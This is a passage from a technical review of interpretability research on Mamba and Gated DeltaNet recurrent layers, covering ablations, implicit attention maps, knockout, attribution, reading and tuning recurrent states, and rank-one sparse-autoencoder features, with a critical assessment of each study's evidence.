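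By this test, set A and set B, an equally large set of the most active heads, were both clearly important. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 heads, and they shared only 13. The table shows the extra loss, in nats, from silencing each set compared with silencing random heads. One nat means the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and a negative number means silencing the set did less damage than silencing random heads.

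| Model and tokens predicted | Set A | Set B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

The test partly explains this. A set can pass without being complete or unique, as long as it contains enough heads that matter more than random ones. A few heads with large effects can also be enough to make a large set pass. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, silencing only the 13 shared heads raised the loss by 1.26 nats at the start of a text, while silencing the rest of set B had no clear effect there.

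However, in every row, at least one of the two sets still did damage after Jiang and Zhang took the shared heads out. The heads that matter are therefore spread more widely than either selection method can find. They suspect this is because all the channels in a Mamba-2 head share one step size, so the same head has to respond to several kinds of boundary. They tried to imitate this by grouping Mamba-1 channels at random, but the share of start specialists stayed at about 29%, far from the 5% in Mamba-2. Coarser units alone therefore don't produce the pattern. A shared step size may, but Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also differ in other ways.

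The heads may also have passed for reasons unrelated to the step size that led to their selection. When Jiang and Zhang intervened on the step size of the start specialists in Mamba-2, the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. However, the intervention set only the step-size input to zero. This removed the current token's contribution but left dt_bias, a parameter outside the projection, in place, so the heads still took steps of an ordinary size. The experiment shows that token-by-token variation in the step size hardly matters for these predictions, but it doesn't show that the step size as a whole is unimportant.

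Similar activations were also a poor guide to function. "Dual" heads, which respond to exactly two kinds of boundary token, had similar activation patterns for the opening marker and newlines (cosine similarity of about 0.9), but random heads from the same layers reached 0.82 to 0.86. Silencing the dual heads did not reproduce the effects of silencing the specialists.

In Mamba-1, silencing the start-specialist channels raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than silencing random channels in the smallest model, and by 2.13 more in the largest. Jiang and Zhang conclude that their method does find the units that matter at this finer level. I'm less sure that these units are unique. In a test of finding an item hidden in a 1,024-token text, silencing the start specialists reduced successes from 30 out of 30 to zero in the largest Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models. Silencing other units with large step-size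 signals left Mamba-2's performance intact but also reduced Mamba-1's successes to zero.

They recommend finding a second set of units with a different measure, then ablating the units that belong to only one of the two sets. This adds two ablation runs and would be worth doing in hybrids, which they did not test.

### What Mamba forgets

Decay factors show how fast a head loses old content, but not which content the whole model loses. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) investigates this by trying to reconstruct the text from the state. A frozen Mamba-1 model processed a passage of 4 to 256 tokens. Its final recurrent states and convolution histories were then passed to a second copy of the model, which had been trained to reconstruct the passage.

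With the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction fell from 98.6 out of 100 for 4-token passages to 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better. Tokens near the beginning of a passage were missing up to six times as often as those near the end, as expected if later tokens displace earlier ones.

Reconstruction was much worse for some kinds of content than for others. In news articles at 256 tokens, the smallest model's reconstructions omitted 50.8% of numbers, more than any other part of speech, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model's omitted 22.7%. Among names, those of organisations were omitted most often, at 35.8% and 12.3% respectively. Mathematical text scored 41.6 at 256 tokens, compared with 69.7 for web pages. Tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, while versions of the same tweets in Standard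 American English scored 65.3. When the passage was a single token repeated many times, the reconstruction usually contained the right token but repeated it the wrong number of times.

Hossain and colleagues connect these losses to training. In a sample of the training data, each distinct number appeared only 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. Lack of space is an unlikely explanation, because the smallest model's recurrent states contain about 590,000 values, and 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take only about 4,000 bits to store.

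The main difficulty is that the decoder is a language model, so it can often predict a missing "the" from the surrounding words but not a missing "42". Numbers would then have higher omission rates even if the state had lost every kind of token equally. The study also found more omissions in passages that were less predictable to the model, and random sequences of numbers scored just 0.5 at 256 tokens. Both results fit this explanation. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors may contribute, but argue that the method is credible because it agrees with earlier findings on length and recency. That agreement supports the overall trend more than the comparison between kinds of token.

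The step sizes were not recorded, so the omissions could come from weak writes, fast decay or interference from later tokens. Comparing step sizes at numbers and at other words would help separate these causes. In a hybrid, the attention layers' KV cache would still hold the keys and values for a number that the recurrent layers had lost, so these omission rates probably overstate how much a hybrid forgets.

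## Attention maps computed from the recurrence

Decay, removal and the match between query and key all affect how much an earlier token contributes to a later output. Multiplying them together gives a number for each pair of tokens that works like an attention weight. Researchers use these numbers, called the recurrent layer's implicit attention, to draw attention maps for layers that have no softmax and to cut the link between two tokens.

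### From the update to a weight

Let $A_s = \alpha_s (I - \beta_s k_s k_s^\top)$ stand for everything that token $s$ does to old content in a Gated DeltaNet head. The sum over past tokens then becomes

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \beta_i\, k_i^\top A_{i+1} A_{i+2} \cdots A_t\, q_t$$

The weight $w_{t,i}$ is a row vector times some matrices times a column vector, so it is one number. The head returns a weighted sum of values, as in softmax attention.

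It isn't necessary to multiply the matrices. Starting from $r_t = q_t$, one can work backwards through the text:

$$w_{t,i} = \beta_i\, k_i^\top r_i, \qquad r_{i-1} = \alpha_i\,\big(r_i - \beta_i\, k_i\, (k_i^\top r_i)\big)$$

Each step computes one token's weight. It then subtracts from the query a fraction $\beta_i$ of its component along that token's key, because the token's update removed the same fraction of the older content stored along that key. Finally, it scales what remains of the query by $\alpha_i$.

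In the two-token example, with both gates at 1, the query is (1, 0) and token 2's key is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product, 0.6, is token 2's weight. Subtracting 0.6 times that key from the query leaves (0.64, −0.48). The dot product of this vector with token 1's key, (1, 0), is 0.64, which is token 1's weight. The output is $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2 = (0.64, 0.6)$, as before. Subtracting 0.64 times token 1's key leaves (0, −0.48), so an older token with key (0, 1) would get a weight of −0.48.

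| Case | Older token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key products alone | – | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Gated delta rule, both gates at 1 | – | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Gated delta rule, decay of 0.5 at token 2 | – | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Mamba-2, decay of 0.5 at token 2 | – | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Convolution gives each token the previous token's key | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State already holds a value under key (0, 1) | −0.48 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.76 |

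Softmax attention would give token 1 a weight of 0.57 and token 2 a weight of 0.43. Implicit weights need not sum to one, and a negative weight means the head subtracts the token's value. Because the layer normalises each head's output afterwards, the relative sizes of the weights for one query matter more than their total.

Mamba-2 has no removal term, so each $A_s$ is just the number $\alpha_s$ and the weight becomes

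$$w_{t,i} = \Delta_i\, \big(\alpha_{i+1}\alpha_{i+2}\cdots\alpha_t\big)\; k_i^\top q_t$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the step size, which sets the write strength. The earlier formula for Mamba-2 included it in the value. Later tokens can flip the sign of a weight in Gated DeltaNet, but they can only shrink it in Mamba-2, which has no removal step.

### Hidden attention in Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived these weights for Mamba-1 in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. Each Mamba-1 channel has its own decay rates and therefore its own map. A layer in their smallest image model has 384 channels, compared with 3 attention heads in a similar transformer. The maps within a layer share a pattern because all the channels use the same query and key vectors and differ only in step size and decay.

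The maps looked similar to a transformer's for both text and images, with more long-range links in deeper layers. However, Ali and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled each map before drawing it, so the pictures don't show which weights are negative, and some columns that stand out have little activity in practice.

The maps were tested mainly on image classifiers. One test compared the regions that a map highlights with the outline of the object in the picture. Mamba's averaged maps classified 67.6% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 59.7% for the transformer's. With a more elaborate method that also uses gradients, the transformer scored 79.3% and Mamba 74.7%. These results suggest that the maps pick out relevant parts of an image, but they don't show whether the model uses any particular link.

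The weights describe only the recurrence. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) adds the convolution, the activation function, the output gate and, for Mamba-2, the normalisation. The convolution is easy to write as a matrix. SiLU is not linear, but it multiplies each number by its own sigmoid, so the paper calculates the sigmoid from the actual input and treats it as a fixed factor.

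With these parts included, pixel accuracy on the object test rose from 74.7% to 79.6%. They then left parts out of the map, without changing the model:

| Parts included in the map | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 79.6% |
| All except SiLU | 79.3% |
| All except the output gate | 75.1% |
| All except the convolution | 70.0% |
| Recurrence only | 72.4% |

Omitting the convolution worsened the maps most. A map with the gate and SiLU but no convolution was worse than one of the recurrence alone. The improvement also held for text, where the attribution score for two Mamba language models rose by about 2% on one test and the error on another fell by at least 10%.

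Such studies usually average the maps over channels or heads, which can hide links between tokens. If one head gives a token a weight of 0.5 and another gives it −0.5, the average is zero even though both heads use the token. Sunku Mohan and colleagues used averaged maps in their steering experiment to weight each position's hidden state when looking for directions to amplify, so their maps may hide links too.

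### From weights to contributions

A large implicit weight has little effect if the value it multiplies is small or the output gate suppresses the product. Pitorro and Treviso (*LaTIM*, 2025) therefore calculate the whole vector that one token contributes to a layer's output at another position. They trace the source token through the convolution into each position it reaches, apply the implicit weights for those positions, and apply the output gate and output projection. The vector's length is one measure of how strongly the source token affects the output at that position.

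SiLU prevents an exact split between tokens. Suppose two neighbouring tokens each add 1 to the same channel. The layer passes on SiLU(2) = 1.76, but their separate contributions, SiLU(1) + SiLU(1), come to 1.46. LaTIM uses the split anyway, as an approximation. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the error averaged 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third. Pitorro and Treviso also replaced SiLU with the identity function and trained the model further, which made the split exact. Translation quality hardly changed (83.3 compared with 83.4), and neither did the quality of the maps, so the approximation seems to do little harm on that task.

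LaTIM was evaluated on tasks where the correct attention map is roughly known. In the first, small models learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should link to its original or to one of the original's neighbours. For Mamba-2, average precision (1 is perfect) was 0.49 with hidden attention and 0.86 with LaTIM. For Mamba-1, the improvement was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.41.

The LaTIM paper then compared maps from German-to-English translation with reference word alignments. In the best layer, the alignment error (0 is perfect) was 0.84 or 0.85 with hidden attention and between 0.44 and 0.52 with LaTIM. A researcher without reference alignments wouldn't know which layer is best, and combining all the layers into one map raised LaTIM's error to between 0.63 and 0.69.

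Wrong answers are harder to diagnose. A 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model was asked for the number stored under the key "itchy-obligation" and returned a different one. LaTIM's map suggested that the model had not focused consistently on the right key, but the hidden-attention map did not show this. This explanation is plausible, but there is no reference map for a failed retrieval to check it against, and Pitorro and Treviso acknowledge that such maps are difficult to assess.

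### Mamba Knockout

Researchers can test whether a model needs a link between two tokens by cutting it. In a transformer, attention knockout does this by setting the attention weight between them to zero. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) did the same with Mamba-1's implicit weights in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. Mamba-2's standard software never calculates these weights, so they rewrote the layer to build the full matrix and then removed the chosen entry. Their method cuts a single link, whereas the earlier method of Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked a token's path to every later position.

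The tests used prompts for 672 facts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the models in the main comparison had completed correctly. Endy and colleagues cut the links to the last token from four sources: the subject ("Beats Music"), the words that state the relation, the first token, and the last token itself. Each cut covered a window of nine neighbouring layers. They moved this window through the network and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer.

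| Source of the cut links | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Falls in late-middle layers | Falls in late-middle layers | Falls in late-middle layers |
| Relation | Falls, then rises, in late layers | Falls, then rises, in late layers | Falls most in early layers |
| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Falls |
| Last token itself | Falls, then rises sharply, in late layers | Little effect | Little effect |

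The subject result is the most consistent. It also appeared in Falcon-Mamba, a Mamba-1 model with 7 billion parameters, and in several Llama 3 and Mistral transformers. In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers were about 70% of the way through the network. This is close to what Sen Sharma and colleagues had found with a different, coarser intervention: a 64-layer Mamba-1 model passes on subject information in layers 43 to 48, or 67% to 75% of the way through.

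Nearly all the transformers depended on the first token, which often acts as an attention sink. The first token was unimportant in Mamba. Endy and colleagues link this to Mamba's lack of a softmax, which is consistent with the usual explanation for sinks.

Oddly, some cuts made the right answer more likely. When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Using smaller windows of layers, they traced the rise to the last layer. They don't explain it. The choice of prompts may be part of the reason, because the models had already ranked the right answer first in all of them. Any intervention that made a model more confident in its first choice, right or wrong, would have looked like an improvement. Repeating the cut on prompts that the model gets wrong would test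 this.

Window size also affects the results. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models, and the cuts harmed these models much more than larger ones. With smaller windows, the smallest models behaved more like the larger ones. The most sensitive layers stayed in about the same place for all window sizes, though the effects were weaker and more concentrated with a window of one layer.

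#### Fast and slow features

Endy and colleagues also divided each layer's features into thirds by their learned decay rates. Cutting the subject's links only in the slowest-decaying third had almost the same effect as cutting them in every feature. Cutting them only in the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect.

The formula partly predicts this. If a feature has lost nearly everything about the subject by the end of the prompt, its implicit weight is already close to zero, so setting it to zero changes little. The similar results for the slow third and for all the features are more informative, because they suggest that a minority of features carries most of what the last token gets from the subject. Researchers can identify these features from the model's weights alone, though the ranking ignores the step size, which also affects how fast features decay on a given text.

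### What a map or a cut can miss

The convolution makes it uncertain which token a link belongs to. An implicit weight connects a query to what the head wrote at an earlier position, and that write usually mixes up to four tokens. Cutting the links from the subject's positions therefore doesn't remove subject information that the convolution has moved to the next few words. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that names entered an important layer's state one position late in Mamba-370M. The convolution also brings the three preceding tokens directly to the last position, where knockout does not block them. LaTIM handles the first problem by tracing each token through the filter, but Endy and colleagues list the convolution among the parts their method can't explain.

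Cutting a link by knockout also leaves some of the token's influence in place. In the example, setting token 2's weight to zero gives an output of (0.64, 0), but the output would be (1, 0) if token 2 had never written or erased anything. The cut removes token 2's value but leaves its effect on token 1. Similarly, in Mamba, the cut token's step size still decays everything before it. Anyone who applies knockout to Gated DeltaNet has to decide whether to remove only the value or the whole update.

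A map describes one text and can't be used to predict what the model would do with an edited one. Replacing a word changes the key and gates at that position, which also changes the weights of earlier tokens. Within a single softmax head, a new key at one position rescales all the other weights by the same factor. In Mamba-2, a new decay factor rescales the weights of all earlier tokens equally. In Gated DeltaNet, the replacement can raise some weights, lower others and flip the signs of a few.

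The size of full maps limits their use. For 32,000 tokens, one head's map has about 512 million weights, and the 2,304 recurrent heads of Qwen3.8-27B would have 1.2 trillion between them. The backward calculation needs much less computation for a single query, because the amount grows only in proportion to the length of the text. For the final token, it would produce about 74 million weights across all these heads.

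Finally, like a residual-stream probe, a map shows only what the queries in the text retrieve. After the same two tokens, a query of (0, 1) would give tokens 1 and 2 weights of −0.48 and 0.8 instead of 0.64 and 0.6. A token with near-zero weights throughout the map may still matter to a later question. Leaving $q_t$ out of the formula avoids this limitation. Each token then has a vector of $d_k$ numbers instead of one weight, and the products of the values with these vectors add up to the state itself.

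### Tracing a response through Gated DeltaNet

LaTIM and Mamba Knockout cover only Mamba, though Pitorro and Treviso expect LaTIM to extend to DeltaNet with some changes. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces information through Gated DeltaNet, but it produces one score for each prompt token, measuring how much that token supported or opposed the model's response, rather than a map between tokens.

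DeltaTrace processes the same stored response twice, once after the original prompt and once after a version in which end-of-sequence tokens replace the context to be explained. The log-probability of the response usually differs between the two runs. DeltaTrace divides this difference among the replaced tokens by working backwards through the network.

When several factors in a product change at once, it is hard to determine how much each contributed to the change in the result. If 2 × 3 becomes 4 × 5, the result rises by 14, and both factors are responsible. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 for the first and 2 × 3 = 6 for the second, adding up to exactly 14. For the recurrence, where values, keys, queries and both gates all change, it calculates the shares in two orders and averages them. A token's share therefore includes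 its effect on the gates and on older content, which a map with fixed weights leaves out. The memory needed grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks and compared it with an earlier method, FlashTrace. When they deleted the highest-ranked tokens step by step, the response's score fell faster with DeltaTrace's ranking than with FlashTrace's on 9 of the tasks. On 48 questions that require combining several facts, DeltaTrace's top-ranked 30% of the text contained every supporting fact 95.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. Both methods did poorly when the prompt asked for eight separate items. The top 10% of tokens included only 14.6% of the relevant text with DeltaTrace and 10.7% with FlashTrace.

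The scores depend on the comparison prompt, and a long run of end-of-sequence tokens is unlike anything the model normally reads. The scores also combine every route from a prompt token to the response, so in a hybrid such as Qwen3.5-9B, a high score doesn't show whether the information travelled through the recurrent states or the KV cache.

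## Reading and editing the recurrent state

To study information that a recurrent layer has stored but no query has retrieved, researchers have to read the state directly, or edit it and see what the model does. Both are awkward with software built for transformers.

### Getting hold of the state

In Qwen3.5-4B, the 32 state matrices of one recurrent layer hold about 524,000 numbers, compared with 2,560 in a residual-stream vector. Saving the states of all 24 recurrent layers in 32-bit precision takes about 50 MB per token, or 50 GB for a text of 1,000 tokens. Saving the residual stream after every layer for the same text would take about 0.3 GB.

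The residual stream is also easier to reach than the recurrent state. Researchers can get the input for *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, a sparse autoencoder for this model, by switching on one option in standard software. To get a recurrent state, they usually have to stop the run at the right token, because fast code doesn't keep the intermediate states. NVIDIA's *core.ssm.gated delta net*, for example, documents a function that processes tokens in chunks of 64 by default, accepts a starting state and returns the final state on request. Researchers can therefore save the state and continue from there, though it's worth checking that the resumed run makes the same predictions as an uninterrupted one. Stopping at every token to read the state loses most of the speed.

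Some implementations also overwrite the state in place. Modular's *GatedDeltaRecurrenceFwd* updates the states in a shared pool of memory and outputs only what the queries read from them. *WriteSAE* points out that Qwen3.5's code also updates its states in place. An experiment that continues one text under three conditions therefore needs a separate copy of the starting state for each. Otherwise, the second condition starts from the state as the first one changed it. Copying made each measurement take about 1.4 times as long.

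Phylliida's *Mamba Lens* avoids these problems for Mamba-1 by computing the recurrence one token at a time. It gives the state at every layer and position its own hook, a point where a user's code can read or replace an activation while the model runs. In Mamba-370M, the state at each hook is a 2,048-by-16 matrix. The example code uses two prompts, one in which Shelby gives someone an apple and one in which Emma does. It copies the state from one run into the other, one layer and one position at a time, and records how much the model's choice of recipient shifts. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a task of this kind in the same model.

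The tools for hybrids are less complete. The interpretability library TransformerLens added support for hybrid models in April 2026, which Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes as rough and proof-of-concept. TransformerLens's documentation of its *gated_delta_net module* lists hooks for the queries, keys and values before and after the convolution, both gates, and the output of the recurrence, but none for the state. During text generation, only the layer's input and output are available.

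These hooks are enough to rebuild the state for reading. A researcher can take the keys after the convolution, rescale them to length one, and apply the gated delta rule with the recorded values and gates. Editing the state is harder because there is nowhere to put the edited version back.

The same module has a function that computes an attention map. Its documented formula multiplies the query-key product by the write gate and the decay factors but leaves out removal under later keys. In the two-token example, it would give weights of 1 and 0.6 instead of 0.64 and 0.6. The documentation warns that the function also skips the rescaling of queries and keys, but it describes the recurrence without the removal term, so a user could easily miss the larger omission. This kind of formula is correct for Mamba-2, which has no removal term, and TransformerLens's *ssm2_mixer module* uses one there.

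### Probing the state and tuning its starting value

In the paper *S0 Tuning*, Jack Young trained probes to predict whether Qwen3.5-4B would solve programming problems from HumanEval, a set of 164. A probe on the recurrent state scored 0.93, and one on the residual stream scored 0.90. Young compressed the recordings with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions that vary most between examples, then trained a logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation. The state probe did best at layer 18 and the residual stream probe at layer 23.

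The gap is weak evidence that the state contains more. With 164 problems, about half of them solved, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.025, as large as the gap. Young chose the best layer separately for each source, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates both by an unknown amount. Young calls the gap descriptive. A probe could also score well by detecting easy problems, which would show little about what the layer stores.

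The paper's main experiment changes the state a recurrent layer has at the beginning of a text, which is normally zero. Young replaced the zeros with learned numbers without changing any of the model's weights. He collected about 48 correct solutions that the model had written for the first 80 problems, then adjusted the starting states to make those solutions more likely. This took 20 steps and about three minutes on one GPU. He tested the result on the other 84 problems.

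| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Falcon-H1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| LoRA | 61.5% | 71.4% |
| Tuned starting states | 72.2% | 71.8% |

LoRA, a common tuning method, adds small trainable matrices to a model's frozen weights. On Qwen3.5-4B, tuning the starting states beat LoRA by more than 10 points on average over ten training runs. When Young gave LoRA as many trainable parameters as the states have, LoRA made the model 15.5 points worse than no tuning. However, LoRA changed only the attention layers of this model, so the results partly reflect the difference between tuning recurrent layers and tuning attention layers. On Falcon-H1, where LoRA also changed the input projection of the Mamba-2 part, the two methods tied.

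Tuning probably brings out skills the model already has. Young switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which left the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at 32.1%, well below the smaller model. Tuned states raised its score to 76.1%, and 48 short solutions seem too few to teach that much programming. Tuning helped less on other tests, adding 4.8 points on MATH-500, 2.8 on GSM8K and none on a test of database queries.

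A starting state fades like anything else in the memory. Young ran the model with tuned and with zero starting states and compared the predictions at each token of the prompt. By the last token, the influence of the tuned states, measured by KL divergence, had decayed to 0.03%. Yet in one run, 23 of the 27 answers that changed from wrong to right differed from the original at the first character.

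According to Young, the tuned states leave a slight bias, just large enough to change the first character, and the rest of the answer follows from that. But the model chooses its first token from its prediction at the last token of the prompt, where the measured influence was smallest. The two findings are consistent only if the model was nearly undecided between two openings on most of these problems. That is possible, particularly if the openings differ in format, such as one starting with code and the other with an explanation. In that case, some of the gain would come from better formatting.

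So a recurrent state can steer a model strongly, even though every token weakens its direct effect. The experiment doesn't show what the learned matrices contain, because Young adjusted all 12.6 million numbers together. In a test with one training run per setting, tuning only the first 8 of the 24 recurrent layers worked as well as tuning all of them (a gain of 23.8 points compared with 22.6), which would at least leave fewer matrices to examine.

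### A few large components

To find out what a state contains, researchers need a way to divide it up. Koren and colleagues could turn a small Mamba's state into a readable table because they had trained the model on a task with known keys and values. Researchers don't have a list of keys and values for a general language model.

Singular value decomposition is a standard way to split a matrix into a sum of components. Each component is the product of a direction on the value side, a direction on the key side and a size, called the singular value. A single write, $v_t k_t^\top$, has the same form, but the components aren't necessarily the things the head has stored.

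The two-token example shows why that can mislead. The final state there was

$$S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = 1.0 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + 0.8 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first component is token 2's value under token 2's key. The second contains token 1's value, but under the key (0.8, −0.6), which neither token had. The decomposition always produces components with perpendicular keys. Token keys usually aren't perpendicular, so the components can't match the individual writes one for one. After thousands of overlapping writes, one component can combine writes from many tokens.

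In *SinkState*, a paper on saving memory, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the singular values of real states. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a Nemotron model with Mamba-2 layers and Kimi Linear on 32 texts of 64,000 tokens each. The largest 2 to 15 components, out of up to 128, accounted for 99% of a state's energy, the sum of its squared singular values. Keeping only the largest 2 to 16 reproduced 99% of the output's energy.

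They trace this to the vectors that enter the state. For each head, they stacked the queries, keys and values from a text separately and looked for the directions that dominate each stack. In books, one direction accounted for 39% to 74% of the energy, and eight directions usually accounted for 73% to 88%. These directions stayed nearly the same throughout each text. With random tokens instead of books, one direction accounted for 72% to 90%.

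The result for random tokens matters most for interpretation, because a direction that is even stronger in meaningless text can't mainly represent what the text is about. The largest components of a state may therefore be a kind of constant background, and the information that distinguishes one text from another may lie in the remaining components.

Energy is a poor guide to information in such a case. Suppose a state consists of a background component of size 10 and one stored fact of size 1, with perpendicular keys and values. The background has about 99% of the energy, but a query that matches the fact's key still retrieves only the fact, and the normalisation after the read-out scales this small output up to full size. Dropping the other 1% of the energy would delete everything the state stores about the text.

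Jiang and colleagues' compression method keeps far more than 99% of the energy. It drops a component only if its singular value is below 1% of the largest one for Qwen models, or 0.3% for Nemotron models. The 1% cutoff corresponds to 0.01% of the largest component's energy. With these cutoffs, accuracy on six benchmarks changed by between −1.6 and +2.6 points, and retrieval from 16,000-token texts by at most 0.1 points. The method still cut the peak memory for states by 37% to 62%. So the models can do without much of what real states contain, but these tests don't show that 15 components would be enough.

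Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, used a harsher method that did reduce accuracy. They compressed a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters by choosing a fixed set of key directions for each head in advance and discarding everything outside it. Keeping an average of 64 directions out of 256 lowered accuracy on a four-choice retrieval test from 70.5% to 60.4%, and keeping 32 lowered it to 56.8%. Jiang and colleagues instead let the retained components change with the text, so the loss may come as much from fixing the directions as from keeping fewer of them. Wan and colleagues also found that 95% of a state's energy usually lay in far fewer than 256 directions, which again suggests that the remaining few percent matter for recall.

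Low-rank states take less memory to store and less computation to compare. Sixteen components of a 128-by-128 state take about 4,100 numbers instead of 16,384. But low rank doesn't make the components meaningful, and a probing method that keeps only the largest directions may discard the informative ones. Subtracting the head's average state before choosing components should remove some of the background. The number of components also varies widely between heads. At Jiang and colleagues' cutoff, 22% of heads in one Nemotron model kept at most 8, while 13% kept more than 32.

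### Features in the shape of a write

Zeng and colleagues transplant whole states, and tuning changes every number in a state. Isolating one stored item requires working with smaller pieces of the state. *WriteSAE*, also by Young, uses sparse-autoencoder features with the same shape as a single write.

Young restricted every SAE feature to a rank-one matrix, $v_i w_i^\top$, where $v_i$ acts as a value and $w_i$ as a key. Each feature takes only 256 numbers. An ordinary SAE trained on the flattened state would need 16,384 numbers per feature, and each feature would be a full matrix that might mix dozens of writes, so it couldn't replace an individual write.

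He trained a separate SAE for each head he studied in layers 1, 9 and 17 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, using about five million states from web text. Each SAE had 2,048 features and could use 32 of them at a time. Training minimised

$$\Big\lVert (S_t - M) - \sum_i a_i\, v_i w_i^\top \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda L_{\text{dead}}$$

where $M$ is the head's average state, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and the last term revives features that have stopped being used. The SAE therefore learned to reconstruct the accumulated state. Nothing in the training rewarded features for resembling the writes that built it.

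Most of the main results come from head 4 of layer 9, where only 316 of the 2,048 features were ever active on new text. Young compared each of these with the actual writes at the tokens where it was active. He calls 222 of them registers, because they pointed in somewhat the same direction as the write, with an average cosine of 0.26 (1 would be identical). The other 94, which he calls bundles, showed almost no similarity. Some registers were active on recognisable kinds of text, such as punctuation next to list numbers or pieces of names that the text had just introduced.

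#### The replacement test

Young's central test was whether a feature can replace a real write. At a token where features are active, he removed the model's own write from one head, inserted the strongest feature in its place and let the model continue. He repeated this with nothing in place of the write, and with a random feature at the same strength. The table gives the median KL divergence from the model's normal predictions for head 4 in each layer.

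| Layer | Learned feature | Nothing | Random feature | Feature better than nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned feature did better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The average over the 15 active heads in layer 9 was 89.3%, so the result doesn't depend on choosing an unusually favorable head.

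Doing better than deletion is a weak test, though. In layers 1 and 17, the feature undid less than a third of the damage. In layer 9, it undid about two thirds, but in a related test there, the model's top prediction still changed at about 40% of positions.

The success rate also depended little on whether a feature resembled the write it replaced. Registers beat deletion 91.4% of the time and bundles did so 89.0% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Features that pointed slightly away from the write did just as well, at 91.5%.

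A comparison with an ordinary SAE suggests a reason. Young trained one on flattened states, took the state it reconstructed at each position, kept only the largest component and rescaled it to the size of the write. Inserting this component beat deletion at 91.36% of positions in layer 9, compared with 91.25% for the learned features. So a component of the whole accumulated state worked about as well as a feature chosen to match one moment. Young attributes this to a single direction that already dominates these states. In layer 9, the largest singular value is on average 6.8 times the second.

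If Jiang and colleagues are right about a background that hardly depends on the text, a feature might pass the test by supplying part of that background while containing little information about the particular token. Replacing each write with the head's average write would test this. If the average did as well as the learned features, the test would provide no evidence that the features capture token-specific content.

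The effect sizes are also puzzling. Deleting a single write in layer 9 gave a median divergence of 1.09. But when Young deleted every write at which a register was active, across 20 passages, the model's loss rose by only 0.005 bits per token. Elsewhere, the paper reports a median divergence for individual registers of 0.0004 to 0.0007, roughly a thousand times smaller than the 0.40 in the table. Averaging by feature instead of by position can't easily explain this gap.

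#### Where replacement fails

In Qwen3.5-4B, the same method worked no better than chance at the one head Young tested, where the feature beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions. This SAE reconstructed its states more accurately than the one for the small model, so poor training isn't the cause. Young concludes that reconstructing the state well and matching individual writes well are separate goals, and suggests training explicitly for the second.

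Similarity to the real writes also fell as the models got larger. The median cosine for registers was 0.262 in the 0.8-billion-parameter model, 0.152 in the 4-billion one and 0.085 in the 27-billion one. Each figure comes from a single head, and the heads are in different layers, so the choice of head could partly explain the trend.

High cosine similarity does not guarantee that replacement will work better than deletion. In one head of a purely recurrent DeltaNet, the few registers had a median cosine of 0.997, but replacement beat deletion only 48.3% of the time. DeltaNet has no decay gate, and a single component accounts for almost 98% of the head's state. According to Young, this component averages over everything the head has written, so a feature can closely match the typical write and still miss what the current token contributed.

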